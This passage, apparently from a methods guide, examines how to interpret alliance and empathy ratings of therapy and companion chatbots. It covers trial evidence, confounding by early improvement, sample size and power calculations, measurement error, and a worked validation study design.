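Users gave Lumy their highest scores on the bond, yet the bond scores correlated least with later distress. Chance could easily have produced this difference in correlations. The published standard deviations imply that the three parts correlated with one another at about 0.64 on average. With 117 people, the gap of 0.10 between the task and bond correlations with distress then has a margin of error of roughly 0.16.

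Schläpfer and colleagues suggest that a ceiling effect may explain the gap, if it is real, but it probably explains little of it. At least a quarter of users gave the maximum on all four bond items, but the median was 4.25, so fewer than half can have done so. If the underlying bond is normally distributed, even giving everyone in the top half the same score would shrink a correlation only from about −0.12 to −0.10.

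They also suggest that a strong bond may be a result of early improvement rather than a cause of later improvement. That may well be true, but it would normally create a correlation with later distress, not hide one. Suppose that people who are less distressed in week 4 rate the alliance higher (a correlation of −0.30), and that distress in week 4 correlates at 0.60 with distress in week 10. Even if the alliance has no effect whatever, it will correlate with distress in week 10 at

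−0.30 × 0.60 = −0.18

This is exactly the figure for the total score. Early improvement therefore better explains the links that CanRelax did show, particularly the one for tasks. The task items are about whether the exercises have made it clearer how to change, and people who already feel better have good reason to agree.

The analysis can't rule this out because it didn't account for how distress had changed by week 4. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression*, a 2020 review, offers some evidence against it. In one internet program it describes, alliance after three weeks predicted symptom reduction even after the researchers controlled for early change. Other studies in the review found a link in some treatment groups but not others.

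A third possibility is that the bond items measured how likable users found Lumy rather than their working relationship with it. Lumy used people's nicknames, celebrated their achievements and expressed empathy. Users may also have given polite ratings because the app itself asked the questions. But their relaxation presumably came from the exercises, and someone can be very fond of Lumy and still skip the breathing practice. If so, the bond should predict distress mainly among users whose fondness leads them to practice. The company could test the same idea by checking whether its users' warmth ratings predict what they do between conversations.

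### Trials of chatbots that write their own replies

Lumy uses scripted replies, which are old-fashioned by 2026 standards. Several trials have tested therapy chatbots that use generative AI, but they mostly report average alliance and average improvement, which can't show whether the people with the stronger alliance were the ones who improved.

| Trial | Compared with | Alliance | Link between alliance and outcome |
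|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot (2025) | Waiting list | About 3.6 on the WAI-SR | Not tested |
| Amanda (2025) | Writing task | 4.75 out of 6 | None reported in the trial's abstract |
| Two AI therapies for social anxiety (2026) | Each other | Rose slightly over four weeks | Weekly averages only |
| AI platform for students (2026) | Group therapy | Not given in the news summary | Indirect, through engagement |

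Therabot had the most impressive results. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* describes how 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used the chatbot or joined a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks. Im and Woo's *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51 percent and anxiety by 31 percent, with effects of more than 0.8 standard deviations. The trial included the alliance as a secondary outcome, but Schläpfer and colleagues point out that it did not examine whether the alliance was related to the benefit. Users also received CBT techniques, daily reminders and something to do while the other group waited,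 any of which could have helped.

Older trials don't supply the missing evidence. Im and Woo reviewed 14 studies of CBT chatbots, but their summary includes an alliance result for only two, the studies of Therabot and XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot.

In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot instructed to act as a relationship therapist. In July 2024, they randomly assigned 258 people with a relationship problem to one conversation with Amanda or to a writing task, in which participants described a recent conflict and then reconsidered it from the viewpoint of a neutral person who wants the best for everyone. Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, and Amanda did no better than the writing task on most of them. Amanda's users reported less of the harmful pattern of withdrawing when a partner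 makes demands, but the writers were less distressed about their problem.

So people can report a good alliance with a chatbot and benefit about as much as they would from writing for twenty minutes. A simple comparison of groups this size can miss a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two may not have been equally effective. The result also doesn't show that either one worked, because people tend to look for help when a problem is at its worst, and some would have felt better two weeks later anyway. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by including a group that only filled in questionnaires, alongside groups that used a therapy chatbot or ChatGPT.

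*Anna vs. Judith* (2026) compares AI-delivered psychodynamic therapy with AI-delivered CBT for social anxiety. Participants rated their alliance and their symptoms every week. Average alliance rose from 22.3 to 25.1 in the psychodynamic group and from 21.7 to 24.2 in the CBT group. Researchers need weekly ratings like these to compare each person with themselves over time, as in the 2020 analysis of human therapy, although four weeks is a short period.

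The trial that comes closest to a positive result involved distressed university students. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who used an AI platform were less anxious after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy. Among the platform's users, a stronger alliance was associated with more engagement and, indirectly, with improvement. This usually means that students with a stronger alliance used the platform more, and those who used it more improved more. Random assignment supports the comparison with group therapy, but it doesn't show that alliance or engagement caused the improvement, because students weren't randomly assigned to different levels of either. Students determined to get better might form a stronger alliance and use the platform more, but recover for other reasons.

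### Companionship and well-being

Unlike therapy chatbots, companion chatbots often aim to provide company rather than improve health, and users may find them warm for years without receiving any treatment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed to them. Its measure of well-being combined six statements about satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support.

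People who used the chatbots heavily at first tended to do so a year later, and heavier use at follow-up was associated with lower well-being. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person (a correlation-like coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14 to 0.15). The product of the two, about −0.02, is the part of the association between chatbot use and well-being that runs through in-person contact. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that is 0.03 points lower on the seven-point well-being scale for each standard deviation increase in chatbot use.

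The coefficients don't support the abstract's claim that reduced contact "mainly" explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. For intensity of use, the remaining direct association was −0.06, about three times as large as the indirect one. The direct association was not statistically significant, which doesn't show that it is zero.

The order of events is also uncertain because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the follow-up questions about chatbot use and well-being. The data would look much the same if people first lost touch with friends and then turned to Character.AI. Initial chatbot use had no reliable direct association with well-being a year later. In a sensitivity analysis, Zhang and colleagues replaced follow-up use with simulated values between the two surveys, and the association weakened as these values approached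 people's initial use.

Dropout adds to the difficulty, since about 63 percent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Participants with lower well-being were more likely to return, and the most intensive chatbot users were less likely to. The published averages for life satisfaction were 4.99 at first and 4.41 a year later, but the first covers all 1,182 participants and the second only the 439 who returned, so the difference is not evidence of decline. The researchers corrected their main models for selective dropout as far as their measures allowed.

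Random assignment can help, but only if researchers randomize the factor whose effect they want to measure. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, for personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voices at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and emotional dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all versions, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this last finding may again mean that lonely people chat more.

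### How the same score can go with benefit or harm

Suppose three students all give version B a 6 for warmth. Ruth feels understood, and this gives her the courage to tell her family and start on the practice papers. A second student enjoys the chats just as much but studies exactly as she would have without them. A third finds the chatbot so comforting that he stops calling his friends. Their scores are equally accurate reports of how the chatbot made them feel, but only Ruth is better off.

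These effects can also cancel out in the average. In an invented example, warmth correlates at 0.30 with doing the exercises, which raise well-being by 0.20 standard deviations for each standard deviation of practice. Warmth also correlates at −0.20 with time spent with friends, and that time raises well-being by 0.30. If nothing else connects warmth with well-being, the correlation between them is

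(0.30 × 0.20) + (−0.20 × 0.30) = 0.06 − 0.06 = 0

Warmth would be helping users through practice and hurting them by reducing their contact with other people, but the company might conclude that it has no effect. A redesign that encouraged people to call a friend might keep the benefit and avoid the harm. The company can detect these two effects only if it measures practice and human contact before it measures well-being.

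### What stronger evidence would look like

A better version of the CanRelax analysis would record distress every week and ask about the alliance as early as users can judge it, perhaps at the end of week 1. Researchers could then compare people who had improved equally by then. With repeated ratings, they could also test whether users feel better after weeks when the alliance was stronger than their own usual level. If the alliance rises only after distress has fallen, it is probably a sign of recovery rather than a cause.

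Chatbots also allow an experiment that would be unethical in human therapy, where half of a clinic's patients would have to be given a cold therapist. Lumy's designers could give every user the same exercises and reminders and vary only how Lumy relates to them. One version would use nicknames, remember past difficulties and celebrate progress, while the other would be polite and brief. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial with steered versions of Llama shows that researchers can keep such a difference constant and that users notice it.

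The researchers would have to check that the warmer Lumy raised alliance scores without also raising expectations or giving better advice. If alliance rose but distress did not differ, higher scores from warmth would not indicate benefit. If distress also fell, the warm style would have helped, though perhaps by getting people to practice more rather than through the relationship itself. Recording practice would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers couldn't be certain because they wouldn't have assigned how much people practiced.

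Such an experiment has to be large. If the warmer version raised the alliance by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of alliance reduced distress by 0.2 standard deviations, the two groups would differ in distress by only 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that difference with the usual 80 percent probability requires nearly 1,600 people per group, many times more than in any of the therapy trials above. A company with tens of thousands of users could feasibly recruit that many.

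## Planning the sample and analysis: a worked validation study

Few chatbot studies have close to 1,600 people per group, and some have fewer than ten in total. The 2025 evaluation in *Empathic Prompting* had five participants, all colleagues from the researchers' lab who knew what the test was about. They looked at emotional pictures, talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on DeepSeek-R1 that also received readings of their facial expressions, and then filled in PETS.

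The 95 percent interval for alpha ran from 0.14 to 0.97, so the scores could have been almost pure noise in this setting or highly reliable, even though the estimate of 0.73 sounds acceptable. Nobody used the same chatbot without the facial readings, so the scores can't support the paper's suggestion that the readings made it seem more empathic. The researchers describe the results as formative and not generalizable.

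### What twenty people can't show

Twenty people are still too few to estimate a correlation. Suppose that among 20 users, empathy scores correlate at 0.40 with the number of exercises they complete. To find the 95 percent interval, a researcher first converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.42

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.24. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of z and converting back to a correlation gives an interval from −0.05 to 0.72, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, describe two questionnaire scales that correlated at 0.69 after 20 participants and at 0.26 after 274. In their simulations, a typical correlation in psychology settled to within about 0.10 of its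 true value only when the sample approached 250.

Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.18, a study of this size has only about a 12 percent chance of a significant result, and any such result in the right direction will be about two and a half times the true value or more. The probability of getting a significant result when the effect is real is called power. In *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) simulated trials of a treatment with a medium-sized effect. The significant results averaged 2.86 times the true effect at 10 percent power, compared with 1.13 times at 80 percent power. Journals publish significant results more readily, so a reader who sees only published studies gets the exaggerated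 figures.

Factor analysis needs even more data because it depends on many correlations at once. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) gave 172 people a 90-item questionnaire about the personality of a GPT-4o chatbot that recommended films. Their theory predicted seven dimensions and a statistical test also indicated seven, but the seventh had no consistent meaning. They settled on six dimensions, which did not include extraversion or honesty as expected by the theory.

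Ninety items produce 4,005 correlations. Even if every true correlation were zero, about 200 would be significant at the 5% level. Chatbots may have no extraversion that users can perceive, but another sample of 172 people might have produced different factors. In the third experiment, a standard questionnaire about human personality also had poor reliability and no interpretable structure. Human personality scales may transfer badly to chatbots, but the second and third experiments had only 223 people combined, so the small samples may partly explain the result.

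### What small studies are good for

A few users can reveal a fault that affects many people. If a problem occurs for 30 percent of users, the chance of seeing it at least once among five people is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. *Empathic Prompting* also examines one team member's conversation more closely. The chatbot repeated itself and made things up about physical activity, and the face-reading software registered anger while the user was writing about tenderness.

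The five colleagues' answers also showed that some questionnaire items didn't suit the task. Their ratings of whether the system understood their goals were low and widely scattered, probably because they had no goals to pursue in the conversation. They also disagreed about whether a text chatbot was "beautiful", an item from the Godspeed questionnaires. Asking five people to explain such answers aloud takes little time and can keep a useless item out of a large study.

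Small studies can reveal harms but can't rule them out. A harm that affects 1 percent of users has only a 5 percent chance of appearing among five people. Even if 20 people use a chatbot without incident, the true rate of harm could be as high as 14 percent, because at that rate, all 20 would still be unharmed about one time in twenty.

Feasibility studies have a similar role. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) reports that employees of one large technology company generally found its chatbot's prompts appropriate and helpful. This is a good reason to continue the work, but the study relied partly on single questions asked after one session and did not systematically check the quality of the chatbot's replies.

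### Many raters, few replies

A study can have thousands of participants and still be small. Suppose 1,000 people rate three replies from version A and three from version B. Some replies are better than others, and the true average ratings of each version's replies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The choice of replies then gives the difference between the versions a standard error of

0.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.41

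Version B's lead of 0.4 points could easily come from which replies the company happened to pick, and adding 10,000 raters wouldn't change that. With 30 replies per version, the standard error from the choice of replies drops to 0.13.

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that ignoring this variation can substantially bias an analysis. It recommends mixed models, which treat both the people and the materials they rate as samples. According to *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), using too few examples can also make it unclear what a study measures. If version B's three replies are also the longest, nobody can tell whether people are responding to empathy or length.

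Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten examples can be enough if researchers choose them to rule out other explanations and then show the result for each one. He disagrees that researchers usually need dozens. He reanalyzed an experiment with 20 scenarios about revealing someone's secret. The average difference was clear, but nearly half the scenarios didn't show it. The largest effect came from a scenario about a man who cut himself on purpose, where participants may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

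The company can write ten matched pairs and inspect each result to learn whether acknowledging a feeling makes a reply seem more empathic. But to claim that B's replies are generally more empathic than A's, it needs a large random sample from real conversations. A live study mostly avoids the problem of generalizing from a few conversations because every participant brings a different one, although all of them come from one version of one model.

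### The design

Suppose the company's chatbot now offers relaxation exercises and weekly coaching, and the company wants to test whether users' alliance scores in week 4 predict their distress in week 10, beyond what their expectations and the chatbot's human-likeness predict. All the figures in this plan are illustrative.

| Part of the study | Plan |
|---|---|
| Participants | At least 570 adults with moderate distress, randomly assigned to two chatbots |
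| Company's chatbot | Exercises, reminders and weekly coaching in a warm style that recalls past difficulties and celebrates progress |
| Control chatbot | The same model, exercises and reminders, with equally long coaching in a polite, businesslike style |
| Before the first conversation | Distress, expected benefit, age and sex |
| Week 4 | Distress first, then alliance, human-likeness, PETS and usability |
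| Weeks 4 to 10 | Exercises completed as a share of those the user planned, and time spent with other people |
| Week 10 | Distress |

The businesslike chatbot is a better control than a waiting list, because people on a waiting list would have no chatbot to rate. Its users also have a real chance of benefiting. Comparing the two chatbots also provides a simple check of the questionnaire, since alliance scores should be higher for the warm one. To limit demand effects, the company introduces both chatbots in the same words and collects the answers on a separate web page.

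The company measures alliance with the 12 items that Schläpfer and colleagues adapted for CanRelax, because the sample size below relies on their result. It names the chatbot in every item so that users rate only the chatbot, and it checks the factor structure within each group. It measures distress with the same 0-to-45 score as CanRelax, and human-likeness with Godspeed, leaving out any items that also appear in the alliance scale.

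CanRelax users set a target every two weeks for how many exercises to do. The company copies this feature because it provides a fair measure of behavior. Someone who planned two exercises and did both has followed through better than someone who planned ten and did four, even though the second person did more.

The main analysis includes both groups but compares people only with others who used the same chatbot. Otherwise, a difference between the chatbots could be enough to create a correlation, as in the PETS videos. The study doesn't test whether the warm style improves health. With about 120 complete cases per group, it would probably miss a difference in distress smaller than about 0.36 standard deviations.

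### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

Before collecting any data, the company publishes its analysis plan along with the results that would count against its claim.

| Result | What the company has to conclude |
|---|---|
| The 95 percent interval for the adjusted correlation includes zero, or higher alliance goes with more distress | The study doesn't support the claim |
| The link disappears after accounting for measurement error in expectation and human-likeness | Alliance may only be standing in for one of them |
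| Alliance and human-likeness correlate above 0.85 within the groups, after correction for measurement error | The two scales are not distinct enough to test the claim |
| The link disappears after adjusting for distress in week 4 | Alliance may reflect improvement that has already happened |
| The link disappears if people who left had improved by 2 points more than similar people who stayed | The result depends too heavily on missing answers |

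The last test matters because dropout can distort the link in either direction. Schläpfer and colleagues suspect that dropout made the link look weaker in their study, but if users with a weak alliance leave because they already feel better, the link will look stronger in the remaining data.

Success would still support only a claim about prediction because, as *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out, researchers would use the same test whether human-likeness is a confounder, a mediator or a rival predictor.

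### How many people?

The adjusted correlation in CanRelax was −0.18. The number of complete cases needed to detect a correlation of this size with 80 percent power, at the usual two-sided 5 percent level, is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3 = (2.80 / 0.182)² + 3 ≈ 240

Here z is the converted correlation, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the desired power. Each variable in the adjustment adds about one person to the required sample. Only 42 percent of CanRelax's users had enough data for the analysis, so at that rate the company would need to enroll about 570 people.

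| Correlation | Complete cases | Enrolled if 42% can be analyzed | Enrolled if 80% can be analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 240 | 570 | 300 |
| 0.15 | 350 | 830 | 430 |
| 0.10 | 780 | 1,860 | 980 |

Spending on reminders and payment for the last questionnaire may therefore improve the study more than spending on recruitment. Better follow-up also reduces the bias from participants dropping out, whereas enrolling more people makes the estimate more precise without reducing that bias.

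There are two reasons to treat 570 as a minimum. First, the CanRelax estimate is uncertain. Its interval reaches zero, and with 117 people, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.18. Second, the study didn't adjust for human-likeness. If human-likeness correlates at 0.50 with alliance and −0.10 with distress, adjusting for it would reduce a correlation of −0.18 to about −0.15, and the company would need to enroll more than 800 people.

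A failed test with 240 people wouldn't prove that alliance is irrelevant either, because even an estimate of exactly zero would have an interval from −0.13 to 0.13.

### Measurement error can hide a link or create one

Unreliable questionnaires weaken correlations, an effect called attenuation. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

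The alliance scale had an alpha of 0.91 in CanRelax. If the distress scale has a reliability of 0.90, a true correlation of 0.20 will appear as 0.20 × √(0.91 × 0.90) = 0.18. Suppose the company replaces both scales with very short versions to save users a few minutes, and their reliabilities are 0.60 and 0.50. The same true correlation then appears as only 0.11, and the company needs about 650 complete cases instead of 240. To get them, it would have to recruit nearly a thousand more participants.

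Error in the variables a researcher adjusts for can have the opposite effect, suggesting a link that isn't there. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperatures removed the correlation, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33, because the ratings captured temperature only roughly.

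Expectation could mislead the company in the same way. Suppose expectation correlates at 0.40 with alliance and −0.40 with later distress, and adding alliance does not improve the prediction of distress. Alliance and distress will then correlate at −0.16. Adjusting for a perfect measure of expectation would bring this to zero, but adjusting for one with a reliability of 0.50 leaves −0.09. The company might then report that alliance predicts recovery "beyond expectation", although the remaining correlation is due entirely to error in measuring expectation.

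A larger sample makes this mistake more likely, because even a small leftover correlation can be statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often researchers would wrongly find an independent effect when the intended rate was 5 percent. With 300 people and true correlations of 0.4, the rate was 9 percent when the measures' reliability was 0.8 and 19 percent when it was 0.4. With 3,000 people and true correlations of 0.3, the corresponding rates were 16 and 48 percent.

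They recommend structural equation models, which use the individual items to estimate measurement error and allow for it. If a study measured expectation with one question, researchers can repeat the analysis under several assumed reliabilities and report whether the conclusion changes. These models need more data. *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize? (2019)* estimates that correlations without measurement error typically become stable at about 490 people. If the company can afford it, 490 complete cases would be a better target than 240. That means enrolling nearly 1,200 people at CanRelax's follow-up rate, or about 610 if four in five can be analyzed.

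### Crossing attributes with methods

Even a reliable score may reflect how people answer questionnaires. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two attributes by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. The company can do this with data it already has. Users rate empathy and usability on questionnaires, and trained coders who haven't seen the ratings score both attributes in one randomly chosen conversation per user. The figures in this example are invented.

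| Pair of measures | What they share | Supports the scale | Sinks the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy questionnaire and empathy coding | Attribute | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Usability questionnaire and usability coding | Attribute | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Empathy questionnaire and usability questionnaire | Method | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Empathy coding and usability coding | Method | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Empathy questionnaire and usability coding | Neither | 0.10 | 0.15 |
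| Usability questionnaire and empathy coding | Neither | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the supportive pattern, the two measures of empathy agree fairly well, although one comes from users and the other from coders. They also agree more closely than the two questionnaires do, so users aren't just giving the same general opinion on both.

In the other pattern, the questionnaires correlate at 0.75 with each other, but the empathy questionnaire correlates at only 0.15 with coded empathy, no more than with coded usability. Both questionnaires seem to have measured how much users liked the chatbot. The company could not use such scores to claim that the chatbot behaves empathically.

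If the questionnaire correlates poorly with the coded transcripts, a claim about how users felt might still be valid, because coders can't see feelings. The second method for testing that claim should be an interview rather than a transcript. Careless coding could also produce a low correlation. If the coding has a reliability of 0.50 and the questionnaire 0.90, a true correlation of 0.65 will appear as 0.44.

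The comparison also needs a large enough sample. A correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.55 with 240 people, but 0.01 to 0.74 with 20, which is too wide to tell the two patterns apart.

Shared methods can affect results even when no user fills in a form. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) run on 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format produced more similar model rankings than benchmarks for the same concept did. Rankings on one social bias benchmark resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than they resembled rankings on other bias tests.

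The company faces a similar risk if a language model codes both empathy and usability, because one overall impression may affect both scores. Human coders should therefore score a random share of the conversations. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate the share needed when a model rates the rest. It also notes that expert ratings remain the standard for judging language models in mental health.

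### A checklist for reading a published study

1. Does the study claim that users felt something, that the chatbot did something or that users benefited, and did the researchers measure that?
2. Which chatbot and version did participants use, when, and did they talk with it themselves?
3. Does the paper print the exact items, including any changes to the original questionnaire?
4. How many people started, how many are in the analysis, and what did those who left say before leaving?
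5. How many different replies or conversations did people rate?
6. What did the control group get, and did its members expect it to help?
7. Would the conclusion still hold at the weaker end of the confidence interval?
8. Does the score agree more closely with a different kind of measure of the same attribute than with ratings of usability or human-likeness?
9. Did the researchers say in advance which result would have counted against them?
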